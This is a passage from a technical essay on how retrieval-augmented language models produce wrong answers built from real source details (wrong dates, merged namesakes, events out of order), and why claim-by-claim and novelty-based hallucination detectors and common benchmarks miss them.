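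AWS gives no example where the answer is just "23.99%", but such an answer could pass both checks. The grounding check might treat it as the charge for late payments, which the source supports, while the relevance check treats it as the cost of the account, which the user asked for. Merging the question and answer into one statement first prevents this, because both checks then evaluate the same claim. A long answer can also pass the relevance check when only part of it is relevant, because Amazon's service processes a response in chunks and treats the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is.

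Microsoft offers a question-answering mode that takes the question as input, but its documentation describes no separate relevance score. In its example, a user asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The service flags the answer and suggests "The interest rate is 4.5%." This correction removes the unsupported number but drops the date, so if rates have changed since July 2024, it is also a wrong-span error.

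TruLens' *The RAG Triad* recommends three checks: whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question, whether it supports the answer, and whether the answer is relevant to the question. TruLens claims that if a system passes all three and its database is accurate, its answers are accurate too. That would be true of ideal checks applied to a complete statement, but a wrong answer that consists only of "1931" can pass all three, because the passage is relevant, it contains the date, and a year is a reasonable reply to a question that begins with "when".

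### Why models pick the wrong detail

Models are more likely to pick the wrong detail when the context contains distractors, which are details that resemble the right one. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) tested models on SQuAD paragraphs with added sentences that looked like answers to the question but were about something else. These sentences fooled most of the successful models of the time, according to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019). People did much better. Their F1 fell by 3.4 points when they saw one altered version of each paragraph, and by 13.1 points when the researchers counted the worst result from up to five versions, but ordinary slips caused much of that larger drop.

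Newer models still have the problem. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) found that making just one retrieved document misleading consistently lowered accuracy. However, some of the altered documents contradicted the originals, which is a harder test than mere resemblance.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how accuracy falls as distractors are added. They gave models up to 128,000 tokens of text that always included the passage with the answer. The rest was a mix of filler and hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question but that did not contain the answer. Accuracy dropped steeply as hard distractors rose from none to 10% of the added text, and then much more slowly. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total drop in accuracy came in that first tenth, compared with the 10% expected from a steady decline.

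Their explanation involves attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input as it writes the next token. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on a distractor comes at the expense of the right passage. Let p be the share of hard distractors, and let r be how many times more weight a hard distractor attracts than the same amount of filler. In a long context, the weight on the right passage is then roughly proportional to

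1 / (1 + p(r − 1))

If r is 30, raising the share of hard distractors from zero to 10% cuts the weight on the right passage by 74%. Replacing all the remaining filler with hard distractors cuts only another 22% of the original weight. For the same reason, filtering helps less than one might hope. Gao and colleagues found that filters helped mainly by shortening the text, and that removing distractors brought a large recovery only when almost none were left.

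Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, hid a fact among sentences from a novel, along with several decoys that gave other values in the same phrasing. They then asked GPT-4o for the fact. It was right in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. All six wrong answers were decoys from the text, so a detector that looked only for invented values would have missed every error.

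Ghaffari and colleagues argue that the right detail must be a stronger match than every competing detail, and that a strong competitor is more likely when there are more of them. If each competing detail independently had a 0.1% chance of being chosen over the right one, the right detail would be chosen 74% of the time with 300 competitors and 37% with 1,000. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 80% over that range instead of continuing to fall, but ten trials per length are too few to show how accuracy changes with length.

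The kind of resemblance also matters. In a second experiment, each prompt contained 300 records, one of which held the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 both scored 100% when the other records were unrelated or covered the same subject but gave different attributes. When every record followed the same template for a different entity, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1 to 96.7%. When the records were about people with the same surname, they scored 100% and 98.3% respectively. Only Claude's drop in the same-template test was statistically significant, and companies have since released much stronger models. Still, the result suggests taking particular care with price lists, staff directories and other documents with similar entries.

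Models can also confuse earlier and later values of the same fact, as in a contract with amendments or a patient's chart. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models long lists in which the values of 46 items changed repeatedly, and asked for either the first value or the latest. With three values per item, accuracy averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Larger models were better at recalling first values but not latest ones. OpenAI's o1 was the best model at recalling first values but ranked 35th on latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both.

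Of the errors on the latest value, 56.1% gave an earlier value of the same item, 42.5% gave no value, and only 0.2% gave an invented one. So when a model gave a wrong value, it was an outdated one about 97% of the time. *Unable to Forget* (2025), an earlier study with a similar test, found more varied errors. With few updates, wrong answers tended to be the values just before the latest one. As updates accumulated, the models returned much older values, and increasingly values that had never been in the prompt.

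## True facts combined into a false account

An answer can contain a recombination error even when every detail is correct. The Tarn Bridge answer "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974. A road deck was added." is misleading only because the order of its sentences suggests that the deck, which was added in 1958, came after the trains stopped.

A detector that works claim by claim splits this answer into "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974" and "A road deck was added". The passage entails both, so the answer scores two out of two.

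### The assumption behind claim-by-claim scoring

That perfect score depends on the assumption that if the source supports every claim in an answer, it supports the answer as a whole. This can be called the conjunction assumption. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) points out that the usual measures of factual accuracy all rely on it. It often goes unstated. *OpenFActScore* (2025), for example, leaves it out when listing the basic assumptions behind FActScore, a widely used claim-by-claim measure from 2023. The three it lists are that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the facts in the source don't conflict or overlap.

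The assumption is logically sound, since a passage that entails two statements separately also entails the two joined by "and". But an answer can mean more than its claims joined by "and". A detector shows that the context entails the listed claims without checking that the list captures everything the answer means. For the bridge answer, the list leaves out what the answer implies about order.

Stricter ways of combining the scores keep good claims from outweighing a bad one, but they don't help with the bridge answer, which contains no bad claim. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* uses a geometric mean, which one weak claim lowers sharply, and gives the worst possible score if the source contradicts any claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) rejects a text if any claim is refuted, labels it uncertain if any claim is uncertain, and accepts it otherwise.

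Splitting is still generally worthwhile. In *CREDENCE*, it raised fact-checking accuracy on all five test sets, by 0.2 percentage points where the claims were already short and by 25.8 points on complex scientific claims. *CREDENCE* also warns that FActScore-style splitting often splits claims too finely and weakens qualifiers, such as how certain a claim is or who made it.

The table shows five relations that splitting can lose. Some examples use the AWS list of bank charges, and the first uses the 1926 road deck of the other Tarn Bridge.

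| Relation | Answer | Claims after splitting | What is wrong with the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what is meant | "Tarn Bridge got its road deck in 1926 and lost its trains in 1974." | Tarn Bridge got its road deck in 1926. Tarn Bridge lost its trains in 1974. | The dates belong to two different bridges. |
| Order in time | "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974. A road deck was added." | Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974. A road deck was added. | The deck came first. |
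| Cause | "Trains stopped using the bridge because a road deck was added." | Trains stopped using the bridge. A road deck was added. | The passage gives no reason. |
| Comparison | "Unlike domestic transfers, opening a checking account is free." | Opening a checking account is free. | Domestic transfers are free too. |
| Scope | "A checking account costs $10 a month only if you make international transfers." | A checking account costs $10 a month. | The fee has no such condition. |

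In the answers about cause, comparison and scope, a word or phrase marks the relation ("because", "unlike", "only if"), so a careful splitter could keep it. In the other two, the reader infers the relation from a shared name or from the order of the sentences, so there is no word for a splitter to keep.

### Summaries made only of copied text

Even copying the source word for word does not prevent these errors. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied 16 systems that summarize a news article by copying sentences or parts of sentences from it, in their original order. Annotators checked 1,600 summaries of 100 articles for five types of problem and found at least one in 30.3% of the summaries. One summary of an article about a plan to clear rubbish from Mount Everest placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which made it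 seem that the climbers had died cleaning up rather than trying to reach the top.

Most of the problems were less serious than that. In 15.4% of summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" had nothing clear to refer to, and in 10.7%, a linking word or fragment had lost the text it depended on. A pronoun referred to the wrong thing in 3.9%, and a false link joined two pieces of text in 1.1%. A further 4.9% misled in some other way, for instance by selecting facts in a biased way. Zhang and colleagues count only the wrong pronouns and false links as failures of entailment, so even a perfect entailment checker could pass most of the flagged summaries.

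They tested five automatic metrics, and four had little or no correlation with the human labels. They also left out one type of error, a false link that no linking word signals, because it was rare in their data and annotators would have struggled to agree on it. The bridge answer is this type of error.

### One name, two people

Chiang and Lee studied what happens when retrieved passages describe different people with the same name. Their dataset, AmbigBio, contains 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each with 4.6 entries on average. For each name, they retrieved five 100-word passages and had a language model write a short biography using only those passages. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Vicuna, Tulu and two sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old.

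The smaller Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to a figure in American football. Nothing in the model's paragraph suggests that it describes two men, so a reader would think the swimmer died at about 34. The paragraph has a FActScore of 100% because one man's Wikipedia page or the other's supports each claim.

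The formula shows why:

FActScore = (1/|A|) × Σ [C supports a], summed over every claim a in A

Here A is the list of atomic claims, |A| is their number, and C is the whole knowledge source, in this case Wikipedia. The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Any page in C may support any claim, so two claims about "Dick Hanley" can both count as supported even if they describe different men.

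Chiang and Lee therefore proposed D-FActScore, which groups the claims before checking them. Two claims go into the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would think they were about the same person. The method then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's page alone:

D-FActScore = (1/|A|) × Σ [Cᵢ supports a], summed over every claim a in every group i

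Cᵢ is the page of the person who best matches group i. Suppose a biography makes ten claims that seem to describe one man, but seven are true only of the swimmer and three only of the football figure. Its FActScore is 1.0, but its D-FActScore is 0.7 because the swimmer is the better match. A biography that introduced two Dick Hanleys and kept their facts separate would score 1.0 on both.

Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models.

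| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | People a reader would count | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

When each apparent person had to match one real person, the scores of Tulu and Llama fell by about 8% to 16%, and ChatGPT's fell by about 6%. The ranking of Tulu and Llama also reversed. Llama copied sentences from the passages well, which raised its FActScore, but it was worse at keeping namesakes apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. Model size made little difference. With automatic scoring on all 500 names, a Llama model five times as large scored between 0.4 and 2.4 points higher.

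Automatic scoring also understates the problem. When GPT-3.5 did the grouping and checking on the annotated biographies, the gap between Llama's two scores was 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 for the human annotators. D-FActScore also needs evidence already sorted by person. Wikipedia has a page for each person, but in a company's files or on the open web, someone first has to work out which documents are about the same individual, and a mistake could attribute someone else's history to a real person.

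Citations don't solve the problem either. Citation recall, a common measure, is the share of sentences supported by their citations. If a biography of Hanley cites the swimmer's page for his birth and the football figure's page for his death, both sentences pass even though they describe different people. So far, this is an inference from how the measure works. The experiment produced no clear cases of a well-cited biography that was false as a whole, because citation recall was only 55% to 73%.

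D-FActScore deals only with identity. Chiang and Lee illustrate what it leaves out with a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so a score based on them would be perfect, even though one doesn't cause the other.

### Events in the wrong order

A year later, *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduced a test of event order called MontageLie. In its opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, which makes it seem to have provoked the violence and changes who appears to be at fault.

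MontageLie has 1,303 items, each starting from a correct summary of a television episode or a literary text. The researchers made the false versions in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini listed the events of the summary in the order they happened.
2. A program shuffled the list by a controlled amount.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary one event at a time, with the instruction that each event took place after everything already written.

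They measured the shuffling by the share of event pairs that had swapped places. A list of n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so:

shuffle degree = reversed pairs / (n(n − 1)/2)

The three events in the Tarn Bridge passage make three pairs. An answer that puts the last train before the road deck reverses one of them, which gives it a shuffle degree of 0.33. Each MontageLie item has four false versions, with shuffle degrees of 0.80 to 0.90 (easy), 0.55 to 0.65 (medium), 0.30 to 0.40 (hard) and 0.05 to 0.15 (extreme). Less shuffling makes the error harder to spot because more of the true order survives. In a human check of 200 false versions, at least 96% at every level had a changed meaning, and at least 98% kept all their events intact.

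The table gives AUROC on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is chance. AlignScore uses a trained model to check the text sentence by sentence, and the judge reads the source and the whole summary together. DoveScore is the researchers' own method.

| Detector | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
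| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore's result is almost inevitable, since the test keeps every individual claim true. But FActScore ran on GPT-4o-mini here, as the judge did, and the same model lost nearly all of its ability to detect these errors when it had to check claims one at a time. The judge's score is more worrying. The judge had all the information it needed to notice the wrong order and was the best of the existing detectors, yet it rated a false summary as more suspicious than a true one less than two-thirds of the time.

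DoveScore adds a check on order to claim-by-claim scoring. It separates claims about events from descriptive claims that have no place in time, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and checks each against the source. It then sorts the event claims that passed, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the answer. The order score is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists.

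DoveScore = α × (share of event claims supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive claims supported)

The weight α is the share of claims that are about events. Take the answer "The bridge opened to trains in 1931. Trains stopped using it in 1974. A road deck was added." All three claims are about events, so α is 1. Each claim is supported, but one of the three pairs is in reverse order. The order score and the DoveScore are therefore both 0.67, whereas the FActScore would be 1.0.

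On MontageLie, DoveScore beat FActScore by 14.8 points, but it beat the same model reading the whole text by only one point, and did slightly worse than that model on the extreme level. So checking the order of events mostly recovers information lost by splitting the text. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs work. It has to sort events by when they happened, not just by where they appear in the text. For example, "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974. A road deck had been added in 1958." gives the later event first without misleading the reader.

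### What newer models catch

Nobody appears to have published MontageLie results for 2026 models. The nearest evidence is in *When Verification Fails* (2026), where Liu, Rao and colleagues argue that the false claims in most tests are too easy. Each one alters a single prominent element, such as a number or a name, so a model can reject it by checking only that element. Their own false claims keep the prominent element true and place the error elsewhere, usually in how several facts combine. They wrote about 200 such claims each for clinical trial reports, scientific tables, and charts.

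All eight commercial models they tested were worse at rejecting these claims, by between 2 and 27 percentage points. These are the results for three of them on clinical trial reports, the source most like ordinary retrieved text:

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False combinations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
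| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |

These rates are far better than the MontageLie scores would suggest, but this task is easier in one respect because the false claims state their error, while the MontageLie summaries leave much of it implied. Claude's drop was small, but it also rejected about a quarter of the true claims. The researchers attribute the small drop to general strictness, not to better reasoning about combinations.

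A further experiment tested whether the models were failing to find the relevant facts. Listing those facts for them did not consistently help, but explaining how the facts fitted together did, so the models' trouble was in combining them. The researchers also told Gemini 3.0 Flash to list a claim's parts before judging it. Gemini became stricter or more lenient depending on the rule that came with this instruction, and whenever it caught more false claims, it also rejected more true ones.

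Other recent work also found that relations are a weak point. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), errors in relations were harder to detect than errors in names in every language tested. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that models often accept false accounts they have inferred from true fragments, and that review by a judge often does not correct the error.

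### Would better extraction expose the error?

Supporters of claim-by-claim scoring can reasonably reply that a false implication is itself a claim. If the extractor had added "The road deck came after the last train" to its list, the detector would have checked it against the passage and found it false. On this view, the conjunction assumption is still sound, and the mistake was that the extractor missed a claim.

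Some newer extractors are designed to preserve the relations between facts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to list the relations in a sentence, including cause, time and comparison, before splitting it. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) restores relations lost in the split and adds the assumptions the sentence relies on.

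Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, examined 451 claims that an existing extractor, SAFE, had taken from chatbot answers. Of these, 12.7% were incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer stated that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, and SAFE extracted the predicted fall without the condition. On average, SAFE extracted about 25 claims per answer and missed 1.24 relations of time, cause or condition. *VeriFact* adds a step in which three models look for such gaps and another prompt repairs them, which reduced the number of missing relations by 37%.

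The repair step is also limited because it finds missing relations by looking for words in the answer that appear in none of the extracted claims. That works for "because" or "only if", but it flags nothing in the bridge answer, "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974. A road deck was added.", since every word is already in the two claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) tests whether the extracted claims together entail the original text. The bridge answer would probably pass this test too, because the two claims together are the original text.

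Extraction is better at catching answers that merge two people. If the extractor makes each claim understandable on its own, "Dick Hanley died in 1970" may become "Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970", which neither man's page supports. But *Molecular Facts* (2024) shows that claims with added context may contain several facts, so a checker may reject the whole claim over a minor detail, and the reader can no longer tell from the rejection which fact is wrong.

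It is also unclear which implications an extractor should add. The two sentences about the bridge suggest that the deck came later. They might also suggest that engineers added it because the trains had gone, or that the bridge stood unused in between. If the extractor listed every possible inference, the detector would flag many harmless answers, but if it listed none, the detector would miss the error. No agreed standard settles this. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works and found none that formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form. They note that making a claim understandable on its own does not settle which period, population or measure it refers to.

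The reply therefore holds for relations that the answer states, and to a fair extent for identity. It is weakest for relations that readers infer from sentence order alone. To catch errors in those, a detector needs a separate check on order or a judge that reads the whole answer. Even when a detector extracts a relation correctly, it must still judge correctly whether the source supports it, and the models in *When Verification Fails* often failed at this step.

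### When a judge rejects sound synthesis

Checking evidence in small pieces can also cause the opposite error, where a judge rejects a correct answer. "Trains used Tarn Bridge for 43 years" is correct, but verifying it requires both the opening and closing dates. If those dates are in different chunks and the judge reads one chunk at a time, neither chunk alone supports the claim.

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, a research assistant that laboratories can run on their own computers. With two Qwen models, Munin answered about 87% of 199 questions about scientific papers correctly. Yet a small judging model found support for only 63% of the claims in an average answer with one model and 54% with the other. The judge compared each claim with one passage at a time, although Munin typically drew on dozens of passages. Fischer and colleagues therefore treat both figures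 as minimums.

They also conclude that the claims without support typically combine information from several passages and are not hallucinations. That is plausible, but they did not count how many did so. Their evidence is a separate test in which Munin received 100 references to nonexistent papers and never cited a false match from its own collection. This shows that it rarely invents sources, but not that the rejected claims were true.

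*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) translated people's written reasoning into logic and found 230 steps that did not follow from the premises their writers had cited. Of these, 191 (83%) did follow from the full set of premises in their problem, so the conclusion was sound but the citation was incomplete. The proportion may differ for claims drawn from retrieved documents, which are messier than logic problems, but incomplete citations cause false alarms there too.

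The obvious remedy is to let the judge combine passages. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) prompts its judge to check first which documents support a claim individually, then whether any two support it together. This would let the judge find support for the claim about 43 years of trains, but not for a claim that needs three documents.

But combining passages carelessly brings back the problem of merged identities. A judge that reads both Dick Hanley pages together may find support for a man born in 1936 who died in 1970. D-FActScore avoids this by combining evidence only within one person's page. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also tries to prevent this error. It lets several passages jointly establish a claim, but tells the checker to refute a claim that gives its subject someone else's attribute only if a passage about the right subject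 contradicts it. If the swimmer's page doesn't mention whether he is still alive, the checker can report at most that it lacks enough information. The merged biography then gets through unless the operator withholds answers that receive that verdict.

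## Detectors that look for content absent from the source

When a language model makes something up, it usually adds words, names or numbers that are not in the retrieved text. The simplest faithfulness detectors, called novelty signals, flag answers with too much new content. They are fast, but a wrong answer built entirely from the source contains no new content, so they tend to rate it among the safest answers.

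### Word overlap and embedding similarity

The most basic signal counts words:

word novelty = (content words in the answer that the context lacks) / (all content words in the answer)

Content words exclude words such as "the", "in" and "could". The table applies the formula to the Tarn Bridge passage (trains from 1931, a road deck from 1958, no trains after 1974) and the question of when cars could first cross.

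| Answer | Kind of answer | New content words | Word novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1958" | Right | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| "In the late fifties" | Right | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| "Cars could first cross in 1958" | Right | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| "1931" | Wrong-span error | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| "Cars could first cross in 1931" | Wrong-span error | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974. A road deck was added." | Recombination error | 0 of 8 | 0 |
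| "1962" | Fabrication | 1 of 1 | 1 |

A detector that looks for content absent from the source gives the right date and a wrong one the same score when both appear in the source, whether the model writes a bare year or a full sentence. It also treats a correct paraphrase as being as suspicious as an invented date, and it doesn't flag a misleading pair of sentences taken from the source.

Word overlap can still be a fair measure of support. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) introduced K-Precision, the share of an answer's words that appear in the passage, which is roughly 1 minus word novelty. On 544 answers, K-Precision had a correlation of 0.50 with human judgments of whether the passage fully supported the answer, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4 as a judge and 0.24 for GPT-3.5. A variant that ignores words borrowed from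 the question did slightly worse, at 0.44. That variant would lower the novelty of both full sentences about cars to 0, so it wouldn't help tell them apart either. The annotators judged support, not correctness, so these correlations don't show that word overlap finds wrong answers.

Embeddings handle paraphrase better. One common version compares the answer with every sentence in the context and keeps the best match:

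embedding novelty = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between the answer and any context sentence)

An embedding model may place "In the late fifties" fairly close to "A road deck was added in 1958", even though they share no content word. The same tolerance makes embeddings poor at separating a right detail from a wrong one. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) attributes this to training, which pulls together texts that share vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" get almost the same embedding as answers to a question about Australia's capital. Two years from the history of one bridge are probably at least as hard to separate.

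### Matching names and numbers

Most of the damage in a wrong answer comes from a few names, dates and amounts, so some detectors check only those, as the program in *HeriKGQA* does with numbers. The method of Jia and colleagues, Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification (EAEV), is much more elaborate. It extracts each name, number and noun phrase from the answer and finds the stretch of retrieved text most relevant to it, called the evidence window. It then computes three terms:

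identity = 1 if either text contains the other, and otherwise a word-overlap score between 0 and 1

semantic = cosine similarity between the embeddings of the extracted item and the window

consistency = (numbers found in both) / (numbers found in either)

A weighted sum gives the item's support:

support = w₁ × identity + w₂ × semantic + w₃ × (consistency + b × anchor)

The anchor is 1 if the window contains key terms from the user's question and 0 otherwise, and b sets the size of this bonus. The weights depend on the kind of item. The defaults are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 for a number, and 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for a name.

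The question affects this formula only through the anchor, and only weakly, because the anchor describes the window rather than the item. Suppose the whole Tarn Bridge passage fits in one window.

| Term | "1958" (right) | "1931" (wrong) | "1962" (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | Below 1 |
| Semantic | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Consistency | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Anchor | 1 | 1 | 1 |

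The invented date scores lower than the two real dates on identity and consistency, so EAEV can separate it from them. The real dates score the same on every term except the semantic one, which may differ slightly. That term compares each date with the passage, not the question, so any difference is unrelated to the question about cars.

Shorter windows can make the wrong date score higher than the right one. If each sentence is its own window, the right date matches "A road deck was added in 1958" and the wrong one matches "Tarn Bridge opened to trains in 1931". Both dates now score 1 for identity and consistency, but if "bridge" counts as a key term of the question, only the wrong date's window earns the bonus.

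EAEV also subtracts a penalty when simple patterns detect an explicit conflict, such as mismatched times or numbers. This could catch "Cars could first cross in 1931", but only if a pattern matches the part of the passage that links 1931 to trains.

To guard against accidental matches, the method recalculates support after each of four changes:

- removing the strongest evidence window
- stripping punctuation and capital letters
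- compressing the spaces
- deleting everything except letters and digits

The lowest of the four results measures how stable the support is. Jia and colleagues reason that such changes should break a coincidental match but not real support. In a wrong-span error, however, the date really is in the passage, so the match is not fragile in this way. The three formatting changes affect the right and wrong dates alike. Removing the strongest window weakens the support for any detail that the documents mention only once, even a correct one. A bridge's opening year, which several documents may repeat, could therefore look more stable than the year of its road deck.

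### A verifier trained on these signals

Jia and colleagues use the formulas' scores to tag poorly supported items in a set of training answers. They then train a language model, EAEV's final detector, to copy an answer and add the tags itself. This model receives the question, the passages and the answer together, so it may learn to detect errors that the formulas miss.

The researchers tested the trained verifier on three benchmarks: RAGTruth, questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and questions about car manuals. Its average AUROC was 0.796 to 0.876, depending on which of three language models they trained, compared with 0.770 to 0.842 for the best rival method. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.770 to 0.783, for picking out individual unsupported items in RAGTruth. Removing the stability test lowered the best average from 0.876 to 0.820, more than removing any of the three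 terms did. All these benchmarks mix different kinds of error, so the results don't show how well the verifier detects in-source errors alone.

One worked example does involve an in-source error. The question asks whether Masherbrum or Khunyang Chhish is taller, and the retrieved text gives their heights as 7,821 and 7,823 metres. The answer repeats both heights correctly but says that Masherbrum is taller. Every name and number is in the retrieved text, yet the verifier tagged "Masherbrum" and "7821 m" as unsupported. So training can teach a model more than the matching terms measure. But the researchers chose this single example as an illustration, and the heights in the answer contradict its conclusion. The verifier also tagged a height that matches the source exactly, so a user might think the number was wrong rather than the comparison.

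### The cost of catching nearly every error

An AUROC doesn't tell an operator how many good answers a detector would block in order to stop nearly all the bad ones. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured this for a detector that averages three scores:

- the embedding novelty defined above
- 1 minus the probability, according to an NLI model, that the context entails the answer
- the share of content words in the answer that overlap little with the context

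Sinha set the detector's threshold using a procedure called conformal prediction. This meant scoring several hundred known hallucinations and choosing a threshold at which the detector would flag about 95% of them, with a small correction for sample size. With 629 known hallucinations, for example, the detector has to flag at least 599. If later hallucinations resemble the ones in the sample, the detector should catch about 95% of those too. Sinha then counted how many faithful answers the detector flagged by mistake at the same threshold.

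| Test set | Where the bad answers came from | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped in from other documents | 0% |
| HaluEval | Wrong answers that ChatGPT wrote | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Ordinary model responses that annotators had marked | 88% |

On HaluEval, the detector was useless at this setting because it flagged every faithful answer as well as 94.5% of the hallucinations. The other 5.5% of hallucinations must therefore have looked more faithful to the detector than any faithful answer in the test. The RAGTruth figure comes from only 65 faithful answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 95%.

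The averaged score had an AUROC of 0.81 on HaluEval, but its false positive rate was 100% when it was set to catch 95% of hallucinated answers. Sinha explains the contrast with the NLI model's scores. Faithful answers had an average entailment probability of 0.93 and hallucinated ones 0.42, but some hallucinated answers scored close to 1. To catch 95% of hallucinated answers, the detector had to flag anything below about 0.999, and almost no faithful answer scored that high. A logistic regression that learned how to weight the three scores raised the AUROC to 0.83 but left the false positive rate at 100%.

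Sinha also had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, judge 200 HaluEval answers. It wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful ones, compared with 100% for the similarity detector, which Sinha takes as proof that a reasoning model can solve a task that surface similarity can't. But the judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations, so the two figures were measured at different catch rates. At a 67% catch rate, a score with an AUROC of 0.81 would flag at most 58% of faithful answers, and possibly far fewer. The judge may well still be better, but by less than the gap between 7% and 100% suggests. Its catch rate is also uncertain, because the overall score in another version of the paper implies a rate near 89%.

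The judge's prompt also left out the question, so the judge could not have identified a bare "1931" as a wrong answer about cars.

### What the test answers were really testing

ChatGPT wrote the HaluEval errors on instruction, though Sinha describes them as real hallucinations, in contrast to the synthetic ones made by swapping. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and some background text, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer. ChatGPT wrote two versions and then picked the more convincing one. This makes the test deliberately hard, but the errors may differ from those that a model makes while trying to answer correctly.

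It is also unclear how many of the wrong answers are in-source errors. ChatGPT wrote 5,102 of the 10,000 under an instruction to be too general or too specific, 1,240 under an instruction to reason badly from the background text, and the other 3,658 under instructions to contradict that text or misunderstand the question. Misunderstanding the question can lead to a wrong-span error, and bad reasoning can lead to a recombination error. But the instructions also allowed ChatGPT to invent facts. In one of the examples it was shown, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the wrong one is U.S. Highway 70, but the number 70 doesn't appear in the background text.

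RAGTruth consists of ordinary responses, and its annotators separated baseless information from conflicts with the source. *RAGTruth* (2024) describes an evident conflict as a clear contradiction, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name, and a subtle conflict as one that shifts the intended meaning. A conflict is an in-source error if the model gave the subject a number that belongs to another item in the source, but not if it garbled the number. The labels don't distinguish these cases, so the 88% figure covers a mixture of errors and can't serve as an estimate for in-source errors.

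The swapped answers are easier to interpret, since none of them is an in-source error. Each came from a different document, so it probably introduced a new topic as well as a wrong fact. If the question is when cars could first cross Tarn Bridge and the answer is the name of an enzyme, almost any novelty signal will detect the mismatch. A detector can get a perfect score on such a test even if it can't distinguish between two dates in the same passage.

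A fairer test would replace the right answer with another detail from the same passage, such as "1931" instead of "1958". If every answer in a test set is a bare detail copied from its passage, right and wrong answers all have a word novelty of 0, so the detector has to flag all of them or none. More generally, when a score has the same distribution for right and wrong answers, a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong ones also flags about 95% of the right ones.

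A benchmark that avoids swaps between documents can still be unsound, because wrong answers can differ from right ones in other irrelevant ways, commonly in length. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) left HaluEval out of its tests because choosing the shortest answer picks the right one 95.9% of the time. A classifier that looked only at which words were present, ignoring their order, reached an AUROC of 0.966. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found more broadly that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0 in 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings. By contrast, 71.1% of the hallucinated answers and 66.9% of the faithful ones contained a digit, so checking that an answer contains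 a number does little to show whether the number is right.

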